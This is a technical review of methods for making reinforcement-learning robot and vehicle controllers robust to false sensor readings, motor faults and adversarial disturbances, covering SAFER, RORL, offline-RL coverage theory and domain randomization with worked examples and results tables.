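For example, three equally likely actions might have Q_r = (2, 1, 0) and Q_c = (1, 0, 0), so that the most rewarding action is also the only costly one. If λ = 2 and η = 1, the exponents are 0, 1 and 0. The weights are then 1, 2.72 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. With λ = 0, which ignores cost, the probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising λ from 0 to 2 therefore lowers the expected cost from 0.67 to 0.21 and the expected reward from 1.58 to 1.00.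 The KL divergence between the λ = 2 probabilities and the original equal ones is 0.12. Liu and colleagues allow an average of 0.1 for their simulated car, so if every state looked like this one, the optimization would give a slightly larger η and the probabilities would change less.

Real actions are continuous, so SAFER samples 32 or 64 of them in each state and reweights those. This gives good actions only for the stored states, so a neural network must learn a policy that also covers the states in between. This is ordinary supervised learning with the reweighted actions as labels, so the defender can use the adversarial training that works for image classifiers. SAFER trains the network to choose the reweighted actions at both the true state s and the false reading ν(s), where ν is the attacker. It recomputes the false readings in every round and gradually increases their size from 0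 to ε, because full-strength attacks at the start make training unstable.

Training on false readings alone would not work. If an attacker reports a distance of 0.50 metres both when the true distance is 0.48 and when it is 0.52, a policy trained only on the reports learns what to do at 0.50 but not at 0.48 or 0.52. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that policies which behave differently on true readings can behave identically under attack, so attacked inputs alone cannot determine the right policy.

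### Attacks on stored states

Computing the attack in step 4 requires no attacked run because false readings never enter the physics. In Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, the same point appears as a condition of the problem: the perturbation deceives only the policy, and the next state still follows from the true state and the chosen action. For a stored state s, the defender can therefore try a false reading s̃, compute the action π would choose on seeing it, and look up what that action would cost in the true state:

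ν(s) = the s̃ within ε of s that maximizes Q_c(s, π(s̃)).

The search again uses projected gradient descent, with Q_c in place of the classifier's loss. The formula evaluates Q_c at s, not s̃, because the cost depends on where the car really is. Using s also helps in practice, because the network for Q_c was trained on stored states and may be unreliable on readings absent from them.

The procedure depends on Q_c being accurate. If Q_c underestimates the cost of a dangerous action, the search will not target readings that provoke it, and the policy will not be trained against them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that costs are hard to estimate accurately when violations are rare and their causes lie many steps back, and give this as the reason for testing SAFER only on simple tasks. Violations in real driving are typically rare and have distant causes.

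### What the cost bounds guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected cost under any attack within ε, first for a policy that has trained on true states only and then for one that has also trained on false readings. Both assume that the policy was safe before the update. For ordinary training, the limit is

κ + 2C [ (d + Lε)/(1 − γ) + (√(2ξ) γd + 4γL²ε²)/(1 − γ)² ] · M,

and for training on false readings it is

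κ + 2C [ d′/(1 − γ) + √(2ξ′) γd′/(1 − γ)² ] · M.

C is the largest possible cost in one step, and M is a factor that depends on γ and on how easily the machine can enter an unsafe state. The largest change in the action probabilities during the update is d, and d′ is the largest difference between the new policy's action probabilities on false readings and the old policy's on true ones. The designer sets ξ and ξ′, the limits on the average KL divergence of these changes.

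The important difference between the two limits is L, which measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities can change when its input changes slightly. A neural network trained in the ordinary way may have a very large L, which makes the first limit almost uninformative. The second limit contains ξ′ instead of L, and the designer can lower ξ′.

However, the second limit is also a very weak numerical guarantee. With γ = 0.995, the value Liu and colleagues list for their comparison methods, 1/(1 − γ)² is 40,000 and M is at least 199. At the settings they use for ξ′, the limit exceeds the largest possible total cost unless d′ is below about 0.0001, and updates that small would hardly train anything. The theorem is more useful as a guide to what the designer should control, and experiments support that reading. When Liu and colleagues raised ξ′ for the simulated car from 0.01 to 0.09,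 the cost under the worse of the two attacks rose steadily from 0 to 5.76. Tighter settings generally made the robots safer under attack but lowered their reward without an attack.

### Results on simulated robots

Liu and colleagues tested SAFER on a simulated ball, car, drone and four-legged "ant". The ball and car had to circle inside a region narrower than the circle that would earn the most reward, while the drone and ant had to run along a track. Each result averages 50 episodes and five training runs with different random seeds. The table gives reward and then cost, averaged over episodes with no attack, with the maximum-cost attack and with the maximum-reward attack. The designer's cost limit was 5 per episode.

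| | No defence | Random noise in training | Training on attacked runs | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 629 / 21.91 | 581 / 12.35 | 527 / 1.16 | 632 / 0.82 |
| Car-Circle | 276 / 32.11 | 184 / 3.27 | 307 / 0.25 | 302 / 0.14 |
| Drone-Run | 363 / 44.93 | 307 / 37.65 | 276 / 0.68 | 208 / 0.44 |
| Ant-Run | 695 / 83.84 | 701 / 91.71 | 650 / 0.62 | 522 / 0.83 |

The undefended method, CVPO, is the earlier algorithm on which SAFER builds. Its policies are safe when nobody attacks, with an average cost below 1 on all four robots, but unsafe under attack. SAFER keeps the average cost below 1 in every task. ADV-PPOL, which trains on attacked runs, does the same except on the ball, where its average is 1.16. Their differences in cost are too small to matter, given how much individual results vary. On the car, for example, the standard deviations are 0.76 for SAFER and 1.08 for ADV-PPOL.

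Training on clean data thus made the controller as safe as training on attacked data, at least against these two attackers. But SAFER earned less reward than ADV-PPOL on the two running tasks, 25% less with the drone and 20% less with the ant. It earned more with the ball and about the same with the car. A defender could not have predicted the losses from the method alone.

Random noise is a poor substitute for a search here too. It helped on the car, but the ant was slightly less safe with it than with no defence. Keeping the policy smooth, so that nearby readings lead to similar actions, was not enough either. SA-PPOL, which does this and earns good reward under attack, had an average cost of 56.09 on the car. Replacing its usual training attack with the maximum-cost attack reduced this only to 49.48. A fairly steady policy can still cross the boundary if pursuing reward already takes it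 close.

Liu and colleagues also adapted ADV-PPOL's approach to an off-policy method, ADV-CVPO, which attacks the policy while it gathers data and stores the false readings with the rest of the record. It failed on every robot. The car earned a reward of 0.49, meaning it had hardly learned to move, while the drone and the ant were about as unsafe as with no defence. One difficulty, as Nakanishi and colleagues point out, is that stored attacks become outdated as the policy changes, just as they do for a classifier.

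Staleness can't be the whole explanation, though. In another variant, Liu and colleagues stored clean runs and computed new attacks each time they drew data from the store, but average costs were still between 14.02 and 40.57. The main difference from SAFER is that this variant used the false readings in every part of training, including the estimates of reward and cost, whereas SAFER uses them only to fit the policy. Costs probably stayed high because the value estimates learned to connect what happened in one state with a reading from another. If the car leaves the track from 0.48 metres but the recorded reading is 0.53, the network learns to predict that outcome from 0.53 instead of 0.48.

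Removing any of three parts of SAFER reduced either reward or safety. Without training on true states, the car's average reward fell from 302 to 11, as expected from the argument about ambiguous reports. Without the KL limit on how far false readings can move the policy, the car's reward rose to 361, but its cost rose from 0.14 to 23.53. Without the term that steers the policy towards the reweighted actions under attack, the ant's reward fell from 522 to 179, although it remained safe.

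These results cover a narrow range of conditions. SAFER trained against the maximum-cost attacker, and the tests used that attacker and the maximum-reward one, with the same ε and the same kind of search as in training. They don't show how the car would behave if the readings were off by twice as much, or if the attacker could falsify one sensor completely and leave the others alone. The tests also didn't use a physical robot, so dirt, delay and drift didn't affect the readings.

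SAFER also needs new runs throughout training. Liu and colleagues report that, in a simulator, it reached a given reward with far fewer safety violations than the methods that train on attacked runs, partly because it reuses old data. But it still committed some violations, and an owner who cannot let a half-trained policy control the machine has to work from a fixed log.

### Learning from a fixed log

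If SAFER overestimates an action's value, its policy will soon try the action, and the next batch of data will correct the estimate. A policy trained on a fixed log, without new runs, never gets that correction, so it can come to prefer an action because the log contains too few examples to show that the action is bad. Most offline methods respond conservatively, either by staying close to the logged actions or by assigning low values to unfamiliar ones.

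False readings make it harder to train a controller from logs, because the logs may not contain similar readings. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022) show this problem in *RORL* with CQL, a popular offline method. They slightly shifted the readings given to a CQL-trained policy for a simulated walking robot. The estimated values swung sharply between neighbouring readings, and the robot performed worse. Smoothing the values fixes the swings, but it can spread a high value from a well-recorded state to a dangerous neighbouring state that the logs do not cover.

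Their method, RORL, therefore combines three additions to ordinary offline training, and all of them use artificial readings near the logged ones:

- It smooths the values by searching for the nearby reading that changes an action's value the most and reducing the difference. It penalizes an overestimate more heavily than an underestimate.
- It smooths the policy in the same way, by searching for the nearby reading that changes the action probabilities the most.
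- It lowers the value of actions the policy might take on unfamiliar readings. Ten networks estimate each value, and RORL treats their disagreement as a sign that the log has little to say. If their estimates have a standard deviation of 2, the training target is 2 lower.

Yang and colleagues tested RORL on D4RL, a public collection of logs from simulated robots, where a score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. Without attacks, RORL averaged 85.7 over 15 logs, ahead of 82.9 for EDAC, the best earlier method in the comparison. This gain is surprising because the robust classifiers described above all lost accuracy on clean images. It probably arises because a little smoothing helps the policy handle normal states that fall between the recorded ones.

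Yang and colleagues used different policies for the clean scores and the attack tests, so the gain does not show that a controller can be made robust without losing clean performance. For the clean scores, including the 85.7, they trained with tiny perturbations of at most 0.01. For the attack tests, they trained with perturbations of up to 0.07, and these policies outperformed EDAC and a simpler ten-network method on three logs, under attacks ranging from 0 to 0.3. When Yang and colleagues removed RORL's additions one at a time on a walking task, the penalty on unfamiliar readings mattered most and value smoothing mattered least. Policy smoothing mattered mainly for attacks above 0.2.

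Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024) tested smoothing without such a penalty in *Towards Robust Policy* and found much less benefit. They added either policy smoothing or value smoothing to TD3+BC, a simple offline method that improves on the logged actions while staying close to them. They used D4RL logs for three robots, five random seeds and ε = 0.05. On a scale where 1 is expert performance, the undefended policies scored 0.87 without attacks and 0.53 on average under attack. Policy smoothing raised the average score under attack to 0.57, and value smoothing raised it to 0.55, so the better defence recovered about an eighth of the lost performance. These results may overstate the benefit, since the team tried several strengths for each defence and reported the best.

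The defences sometimes made an attack more damaging, which the averages do not show. With logs from a half-trained policy, the undefended walking robot scored 19.89 out of 100 under an attack based on the value estimates. It scored 17.27 with policy smoothing and 15.89 with value smoothing. With a log mixing expert and mediocre runs, policy smoothing raised its score under the same attack from 43.86 to 70.34. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that value smoothing needs a log with both varied situations and good performance. That would limit its use with logs of careful human driving, which show good performance in a narrow range of situations.

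RORL and TD3+BC differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, and Nguyen and colleagues do not test RORL. The contrast is still consistent with the tests that removed parts of RORL, in which the kind of smoothing Nguyen and colleagues relied on was not what helped most. Both teams measured only reward. SA-PPOL's 56.09 on the car shows that a policy can keep its reward under attack and still become unsafe, so neither fixed-log result shows that a vehicle would stay within its limits.

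Another way to use a fixed log is to train a model that repairs the readings, leaving the policy unchanged. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) describes DMBP, a diffusion model trained on unperturbed logs. DMBP removes what looks like a perturbation from each incoming reading and passes the cleaned state to an ordinary policy. The owner has to set the number of cleaning steps by hand for each size and type of noise. That may be acceptable for a sensor with known faults, but the owner won't know the size of an attacker's next false reading in advance.

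### Planning for attacks that continue

The attacks in SAFER have a subtler limitation. SAFER estimates costs from unattacked runs, so its estimates predict what happens if the policy sees one false reading now and true readings from then on, but a real attacker can falsify every reading. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a traveller who can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. The narrow bridge is better in clear weather, but the traveller should take the wide one in fog. If the plan assumes that the fog will lift after the first step, the traveller won't choose the wide bridge, however steady each step is.

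The usual defense against false sensor readings is to train an attacker as a second policy and alternate between training it and training the controller. The attacker learns to deceive the current controller, then the controller learns to withstand the attacker. This takes about twice as much interaction, and all the added interaction happens under attack. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid this extra interaction with a method called virtual alternative training. The attacker gains exactly what the controller loses, so an estimate of the controller's loss from each false reading is also an estimate of the attacker's gain, and the attacker needs no training runs.

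In one version of the method, the attacker chooses false readings with probability

ν(s̃ | s) ∝ p(s̃ | s) · exp( −V(s, s̃) / α ).

V(s, s̃) is the controller's expected future reward when the true state is s and it acts on s̃. p is the distribution over plausible readings, for example a uniform distribution over all those within ε. The formula resembles SAFER's reweighting with the sign reversed. If three equally plausible readings have values of 3, 2 and 1 for the controller and α = 1, the attacker shows them with probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. A smaller α concentrates the attack on the worst reading. The Bellman equation uses this attacker at the next state too, so each value includes the effect of future attacks. Another version of the attacker shows the worst reading a fixed share of the time and a random one otherwise.

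Nakanishi and colleagues tested their policies against eight attacks, four of which used attackers trained against the finished policy. The table gives each policy's average reward under the attack that reduced it most. SAC is a standard off-policy algorithm, and Robust-SAC adds policy smoothing to it.

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | −51 | 2,979 | 337 | −1,953 |
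| Robust-SAC | 2,026 | 2,947 | 5,180 | 68 |
| Virtual training, mostly worst reading | 4,647 | 3,212 | 3,442 | 1,487 |
| Virtual training, weighted readings | 3,584 | 2,986 | 4,981 | 2,757 |

Virtual training helps most on HalfCheetah and Ant, where smoothing fails. On Walker2d, smoothing alone does better than either version of virtual training, and on Hopper the undefended policy was already fairly robust. Which version works better depends on the robot, so a defender would have to train and test both. On Ant, an older method called Robust-PPO scored 3,196, beating both versions, but it used 10 million steps of interaction while they used 3 million.

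On HalfCheetah, this robustness clearly reduces performance when there are no attacks. Plain SAC scores 10,985, while the more robust version of virtual training scores 6,027.

Virtual training compares more favorably with real alternating training, which relies on attacked runs. Nakanishi and colleagues trained an off-policy version of the alternating method on HalfCheetah for 6 million steps, six times as many as virtual training used, but its worst score was only 1,823. They suspect that the two learners are hard to keep in balance, as each adapts to a rival that keeps changing. More attacked data did not produce a more robust policy, although better tuning of the alternating method might close some of the gap.

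Their tests also give a reason to be careful with SAFER's near-zero costs. Plain SAC on HalfCheetah kept a reward of at least 3,288 under the four attacks that did not learn by practice, but an attacker that did learn by practice reduced it to −51. SAFER's published tests use gradient searches guided by value estimates, and a policy that withstands those could still fail against an attacker that has practiced against it for a million steps. Nguyen and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. When the attacker first collected 10,000 steps of experience with the target policy and learned its own value estimates, the score fell from 0.37 to 0.32.

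Virtual training does not need extra runs for the attacker, but its own runs include false readings. Nakanishi and colleagues fed the HalfCheetah policy false readings throughout data collection and found that an even mix of true and false readings generally works well. On Ant, using only false readings made the policy so pessimistic that training broke down. Collecting data this way is harmless in a simulator, but on a physical machine it would mean deliberately feeding false readings to a half-trained controller, which SAFER was designed to avoid.

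*TCRL* (2026) addresses both safety costs and continuing attacks. It considers attackers whose false readings are linked from one time step to the next, as when a position estimate drifts slowly to one side, and it estimates the worst-case cost without constructing an attacker. Like the other methods here, it assumes that the machine carries out whatever action the policy chooses. A worn motor violates that assumption, and Ayabe and colleagues point out that offline logs typically contain only undisturbed actions.

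## Why clean logs fail to prepare a controller for faults in its actions

A false sensor reading doesn't change the car's position, so the log still contains the right steering angle for that position, and SAFER relies on this. But if a weak steering motor turns the wheels less than the controller commands, the car's next position and reward depend on the action the motor delivered, and a log of fault-free driving may not include that position or reward.

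### A motor at 70% strength

Suppose a walking robot's knee needs a torque of 0.6 at some point in its stride, on a scale where the motor's maximum is 1. If a fault cuts the motor to 70% strength, a command of 0.6 delivers only 0.42, and the leg falls behind. A command of 0.86 would restore the missing torque. But if the stride needs 0.8, the command would have to be 1.14, which is above the motor's maximum, so the robot would have to walk differently.

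If the owner knew that a particular motor delivered only 70% of each command, software could correct for the fault without any learning, by dividing that motor's commands by 0.7. But the controller usually receives only positions and speeds, so it has to handle an unknown fault by reacting well when a leg lags. Logs of a healthy robot that walks well contain few examples of a lagging leg.

The caution of offline methods, which keep the policy close to the logged actions, adds another obstacle. TD3+BC, for example, looks for the policy that maximizes

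Q(s, π(s)) − ‖π(s) − a‖²

on average over the logged states s and actions a. If the log always has 0.6 in this state, a command of 0.86 incurs a penalty of about 0.07. It would need at least that much extra estimated value to be worth choosing. But Q comes from a healthy robot, on which 0.86 overshoots, so both terms favour 0.6.

Ayabe and colleagues state a sufficient condition for this failure. Let β(· | s) be the distribution of logged actions in state s, and suppose the offline method enforces

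D( π(· | s), β(· | s) ) ≤ m,

where D measures the difference between two distributions and m is the largest difference allowed. If good performance on the faulty machine requires actions outside this limit in some states, the method cannot generally be expected to learn them from the log alone. The limit rules those actions out, and the log has no outcomes from the faulty machine that would favour them.

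Offline training may still succeed if the log already covers the compensating actions. This is less likely for worst-case faults, because compensating for them tends to require actions that are rare in the log. Even a log that contains the command 0.86 may not help, since a healthy robot's log shows the result of delivering 0.86, while the weak motor delivers only 0.6. The learner needs records from a robot with a weak motor, or enough records of lagging legs to learn how to recover.

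### Offline and interactive training compared

In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) tested how much such faults matter on three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. They trained three offline methods on logs from expert controllers, and three interactive methods in the simulator without faults. Each fault multiplied each motor's command by a separate constant, between 0.7 and 1.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and between 0.5 and 1.5 for Ant.

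The search for the worst fault uses differential evolution, starting with 45 to 120 random combinations of motor strengths, depending on the robot. It creates new combinations by adding differences between existing ones to the most damaging one so far, and keeps those that lower the robot's average reward. After 30 generations, it has tried well over a thousand combinations, which is practical only in a simulator.

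Under these faults, HalfCheetah's average reward over 1,000 trials per policy fell from 10,814 to 595 for the offline methods and from 7,187 to 4,180 for the interactive ones. On Hopper, policies from both kinds of training failed almost completely, with average rewards of 376 and 426. Ayabe and colleagues attribute the offline policies' greater vulnerability mainly to the offline setting itself.

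Their next experiment complicates that conclusion. They trained the offline methods on logs from less skilled controllers, and on a mixture of expert and less skilled logs. The table gives the average reward without faults and then under the worst fault found. The mixed-log Hopper value, 462, is the mean of the three methods' published scores, because the paper's printed average of 700 does not match those scores.

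| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive, no faults | 3,039 / 426 | 7,187 / 4,180 | 5,641 / 1,427 |
| Offline, expert logs | 2,533 / 376 | 10,814 / 595 | 4,467 / −1,280 |
| Offline, mixed logs | 2,289 / 462 | 9,756 / 1,817 | 4,323 / 1,459 |
| Offline, less skilled logs | 1,733 / 649 | 5,536 / 3,281 | 3,980 / 1,711 |

When trained on logs of less skilled behavior, the offline policies did better under faults than the interactive ones on Hopper and Ant. On HalfCheetah they kept 59% of their normal reward, compared with 58% for the interactive policies. The weakness therefore seems to come largely from training on expert logs, and less from offline training itself.

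Ayabe and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible states and actions a log contains. They sorted the logged state-action pairs into 100 clusters and found that, for HalfCheetah and Ant, the logs from less skilled controllers were spread more evenly across the clusters. For Hopper, the two logs were about equally spread, yet training on the log from the less skilled controller still raised the reward under faults from 376 to 649. Controllers trained on the less skilled logs also learn a slower gait, which may be part of the reason because it leaves more margin when a motor is weak. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of coverage from that of gait.

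Either explanation gives a defender a reason to keep mediocre runs for training. Training only on such runs reduced reward in fault-free conditions by about half for HalfCheetah, but by only 11% for Ant.

### Why perturbing the logged actions failed

The team also tried multiplying the actions in the expert logs by simulated faults and training on the result. Random faults made little consistent difference. Training with worst-case faults reduced average reward even on healthy robots, from 2,533 to 454 on Hopper and from 10,814 to 857 on HalfCheetah. Under faults, the new policies averaged 333 on Hopper and 21 on HalfCheetah.

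Ayabe and colleagues attribute the failure to missing outcomes. They changed the actions in the log but not the next states and rewards, so the policy could not learn which actions would compensate for a fault. In the knee example, the altered log pairs a command of 0.42 with the motion that actually required 0.6, as if the motor were 43% stronger than normal. A policy trained on this log would command 0.42 on a healthy robot, which reproduces the fault in software. A motor at 70% strength would then deliver only 0.29. Random faults reduce performance less, probably because increases and decreases largely cancel out.

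A physically consistent edit would divide the recorded command by the motor's strength instead of multiplying, so a command of 0.6 would become 0.86 and keep its recorded outcome. Ayabe and colleagues did not test this. Even with this edit, the log would cover only movements the healthy robot had made, not what happens after a leg lags or when the required command exceeds the motor's maximum.

### Fine-tuning under injected faults

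In their later study, Ayabe and colleagues used a simulator to supply the missing outcomes. They trained a policy on clean expert logs with TD3+BC and searched for the faults that reduced its performance most. They then continued training in the simulator, applying these faults with probability q. Each new record contained the command the policy chose, along with the reward and next state the altered action produced. They also dropped the penalty for deviating from the logged actions, because keeping it slowed adaptation.

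The table gives D4RL scores without faults and then under worst-case faults.

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logs only | 111.1 / 13.7 | 96.6 / 12.1 | 119.9 / −21.0 |
| From scratch under worst-case faults | 80.9 / 57.0 | 34.2 / 27.6 | 34.4 / 24.0 |
| Clean logs, then simulator without faults | 88.5 / 16.7 | 92.7 / 41.0 | 127.7 / 32.9 |
| Clean logs, then random faults | 102.5 / 57.4 | 93.7 / 51.7 | 134.2 / 56.2 |
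| Clean logs, then worst-case faults | 84.3 / 83.5 | 89.7 / 55.3 | 130.0 / 91.6 |

Fine-tuning under worst-case faults gave the best score under such faults on every robot. On Ant, almost half of the improvement came from interaction alone, as further training without faults raised the score under attack from −21.0 to 32.9. On Hopper, the same training barely helped, so the improvement required training with faults.

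The advantage over training from scratch is less certain because the training budgets were not clearly equal. The two-stage policies trained for 5 million steps on the log and 1 million in the simulator. The paper gives no budget for training from scratch, and the resulting Ant policy scored only 34.4 without faults, so it had not learned to walk well. In the team's earlier study, an Ant policy trained interactively with PPO and without faults earned 2,654 under worst-case faults, about 71 on this scale. The expert logs also contain the results of someone else's earlier training. The experiment shows that fine-tuning greatly improves a policy trained on clean logs, but not how much simulator time the logs save.

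The worst-case faults used for testing came from a new search, but that search targeted the policy before fine-tuning. A search against the fine-tuned policy might find worse faults, just as a new attack can defeat a classifier that resists stored ones.

The type of fault used in fine-tuning matters too. After 3 million steps of fine-tuning on constant faults, the Ant policy scored 49.6 against faults that changed at every time step, down from 72.1 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on changing faults instead gave 97.1 on that test and 103.1 against constant faults. But the same training reduced the HalfCheetah policy's score without faults from 96.6 to 70.1.

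### Adjusting how often faults occur

The results in the table use a fixed q of 0.5 for Hopper and 0.1 for the other robots. If faults are too rare, the policy learns little about them, and if they are too common, it can forget how to control a healthy robot. The adaptive schedule tests the policy at intervals and changes q according to

q ← q + η ( R̄ₙ − R̄ₙ₋₁ ),

where R̄ₙ is a smoothed score from the nth test and η controls the size of the change. With η = 0.3, a rise in the smoothed score from 0.60 to 0.70 raises q by 0.03, and a fall of the same size lowers it by 0.03. Unless q reaches 0 or 1, these changes add up to η times the total improvement so far, so faults become common only once the policy can handle them.

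Ayabe and colleagues compared this adaptive schedule with a linear one that raises q regardless of performance, with both set to give the same average exposure to faults. After 3 million steps, the two were nearly equal under attack, scoring 118.5 and 117.7 on Ant, for example. Without faults, the adaptive schedule did better on all three robots, by 130.8 to 123.7 on Ant, 93.0 to 88.7 on HalfCheetah and 97.5 to 76.5 on Hopper.

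Hopper's score without faults was below the 111.1 it had before fine-tuning. It also went from 100.2 to 75.0 to 97.5 at successive million-step checkpoints, so the large advantage over the linear schedule on Hopper may partly reflect when training stopped. HalfCheetah lost 3.6 points and Ant gained 10.9. An owner therefore cannot assume that normal performance will fall by a fixed amount, and should compare several checkpoints on a machine without faults before choosing one.

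### Planning for a set of possible machines

Distributionally robust offline learning tries to prepare for faults without training on them. It treats the logged machine as one member of a set of possible machines and plans for the worst member. Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, write the objective as

max over π of min over P in U of V(π, P).

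P gives the probability of each next state after each action, and V(π, P) is the expected total reward of policy π on the machine that P describes. The set U contains every P whose KL divergence from the logged machine's probabilities is at most ρ for every state and action.

Suppose an action leaves the robot upright 90% of the time, with a value of 10, and makes it fall 10% of the time, with a value of 0. Its ordinary expected value is 9. With ρ = 0.1, the worst machine in the set makes the robot fall about 26% of the time, so the robust value is 7.4. The learner can compute the robust value from the log because the worst case only changes how often the recorded outcomes occur.

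This choice of set also limits what the method can prepare for. If the logged machine never falls after this action, every machine in U has zero probability of falling, however large ρ is. In a simulator without randomness, each action has one outcome, so U contains only the original machine. A machine with a weak motor is outside U because its actions lead to different outcomes.

A set based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far outcomes move, can include next states that don't appear in the log. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a set to train on logs from the target machine and a similar one. As evidence that this might be needed, the paper reports that a Hopper policy trained offline on large expert logs from both machines lost 40.9% of its performance under a medium change to the robot's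 joints and 72.4% under a severe one.

For transitions from the similar machine, the method replaces the value of the logged next state with the lowest value of any state within a chosen distance of it. A proof shows that performance on a changed machine is at least as good as the learned estimate if the change is small enough and the chosen distance also covers the difference between the two logged machines. The learner must still estimate values for states near the logged ones, where it may have little data.

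### What the log must cover

A log does not have to contain every possible action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces (2025)* explains that a pessimistic method, which lowers its estimates where data are scarce, can compete with any policy that the log covers well. Shi and Chi extend this idea to a set of machines. They measure coverage by

C = max [ min{ d*(s, a), 1/S } / d_log(s, a) ],

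where the maximum runs over all states, actions, time steps and machines in U. Here d* is how often the best robust policy visits a state and takes an action, d_log is how often the log contains that pair, and S is the number of states. If the policy would need a pair on any machine in U and the log never contains it, C is infinite and the guarantee disappears. This is close to Ayabe and colleagues' exception, since the log must already contain what a good policy would do on the changed machine.

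When C is finite and there are enough data, Shi and Chi prove that, with high probability, the learned policy's worst-case reward is within a chosen error of the best possible. The amount of data they prove sufficient grows with C and with the fifth power of the episode length, so doubling the episode length multiplies it by 32. Halving the allowed error multiplies it by four. Their result assumes finitely many states. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning (2023)* allows more general models but also requires the log to cover what the best robust policy does on the changed machines.

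Records of steady operation may not be enough to train a controller, however many there are. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL (2025)* proves this for policies judged by their long-run average reward. The log must also cover the transient states that the machine passes through before it settles. For a walking robot, these would include stumbles and recoveries.

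Robust offline methods have so far shown small gains in experiments. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested algorithms under changes to conditions such as gravity, body shape and motor strength, which ranged from 60% to 140% of normal on the walking robots. On a scale similar to D4RL's, two groups of robust interactive methods beat their base algorithms by averages of 5.5 and 6.6 points. Three groups of offline methods had average gains of 3.8, 2.5 and −0.1 points, and only the 3.8 was clearly above zero. Some of these averages come from a single algorithm, and they exclude methods without a matching base algorithm, such as RORL. Chen and colleagues suggest that limited log coverage and conservative updates may explain the small gains.

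### Testing a log for compensating actions

Measuring how varied a log is does not show whether it contains the right actions for a particular fault. To test that, the defender needs examples of successful compensation. A simulator can provide them, though they are only as reliable as the simulator is accurate. The defender can set each motor in turn to 70% strength, fine-tune a copy of the controller until it compensates for the weak motor, and record the states, the commands and the torques delivered.

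The next step is to measure how far each recorded moment lies from its nearest neighbours in the log, using two comparisons:

- **State and command.** If the nearest logged commands are far away, a method that stays close to the log is unlikely to choose the compensating command.
- **State and delivered torque.** On a healthy machine, the command and the delivered torque are the same. A close match therefore means that the log contains the result of the compensating movement, even if nobody ever issued that command.

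The distances need scaling so that the state does not outweigh the action. In their coverage analysis, Ayabe and colleagues multiply the actions by the square root of the ratio of state measurements to motors, which is about 3.7 for Ant, with 111 measurements and eight motors.

To decide what counts as far, the defender can hold back some whole episodes from the log and measure their distances to the rest. If 99% of the held-back moments fall within a certain distance, about 1% of the compensating moments should fall outside it when coverage is good, while 30% would indicate a serious gap. The defender should count the first moments after a fault begins separately, because a long stretch of steady walking can hide a lack of recoveries.

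In the knee example, the log would fail the comparison of commands but could pass the comparison of torques. It might then be enough to divide the logged commands by the motor's strength or to add records from worn machines. If the log also fails the comparison of torques, it lacks the movements the policy needs, and the defender has to generate them in a simulator or on a test machine. Even if the log passes both comparisons, the policy may not learn to compensate, so the defender should attack the trained copy with a new search for its worst fault.

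## Putting the attacker inside a simulator

To prepare for weak motors, Ayabe and colleagues trained in a simulator that computes the effect of each disturbance. The same approach works for pushes, slippery ground and reckless drivers. The developer still has to choose the disturbances, whether by drawing them at random, training an opponent to choose them, or altering recorded traffic until it endangers the driving policy being trained.

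### Randomizing the physics

No simulator has exactly the right friction or mass, so developers train the policy on many slightly different versions of the machine. This is called domain randomization:

1. Draw a set of physical parameters from chosen ranges.
2. Run the policy in a simulator with those parameters for one episode.
3. Update the policy, draw new parameters and repeat.

*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) varied 95 parameters for a robot that pushes a puck across a table, including the mass of each part of the robot, the puck's friction and the table's height. Most stayed fixed during each episode, but the sensor noise and the time between actions changed at every step. The method is now standard. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes a widely used robot simulator, calls it critical for moving policies to real machines. The simulator can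 also make the conditions harder automatically as the policy improves.

Only the ranges keep the conditions plausible. If they are too narrow, the real machine may fall outside them, and if they are too wide, the policy performs worse everywhere. Some combinations of values are also physically impossible. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) notes that most methods cannot rule these out and suggests drawing transformed parameters instead. For example, drawing the logarithm of a mass ensures that the mass is positive.

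Domain randomization looks for the policy π with the highest average reward, E[ V(π, μ) ], over the parameters μ. A policy with a high average can still do badly in the worst case. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed this with a simulated four-legged robot called ANYmal. Four standard kinds of random push never toppled the robot in 1,000 trials, but an opponent trained to push within the same limits toppled it every time. A controller trained on random pushes of up to 100 newtons withstood somewhat stronger attacks, but a trained opponent limited to 100 newtons still toppled it. The robot falls only after a well-timed sequence of pushes, which random draws almost never produce.

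People are not much better at finding such sequences. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with a joystick. Three succeeded, and the fastest took four seconds on average. A trained opponent with similar restrictions took 1.4 seconds.

### Training an opponent

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) treats errors in the simulator as extra forces on the machine and trains a second policy, the opponent, to apply the most harmful ones. As in the usual defence against false sensor readings, the opponent and the controller take turns training against each other, but this opponent pushes the machine instead of falsifying its readings.

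The aim is now to choose π to maximize the minimum of V(π, ν) over ν, where ν is the opponent's policy. Unlike a random draw, the opponent observes the machine's state at each step and can time its disturbances.

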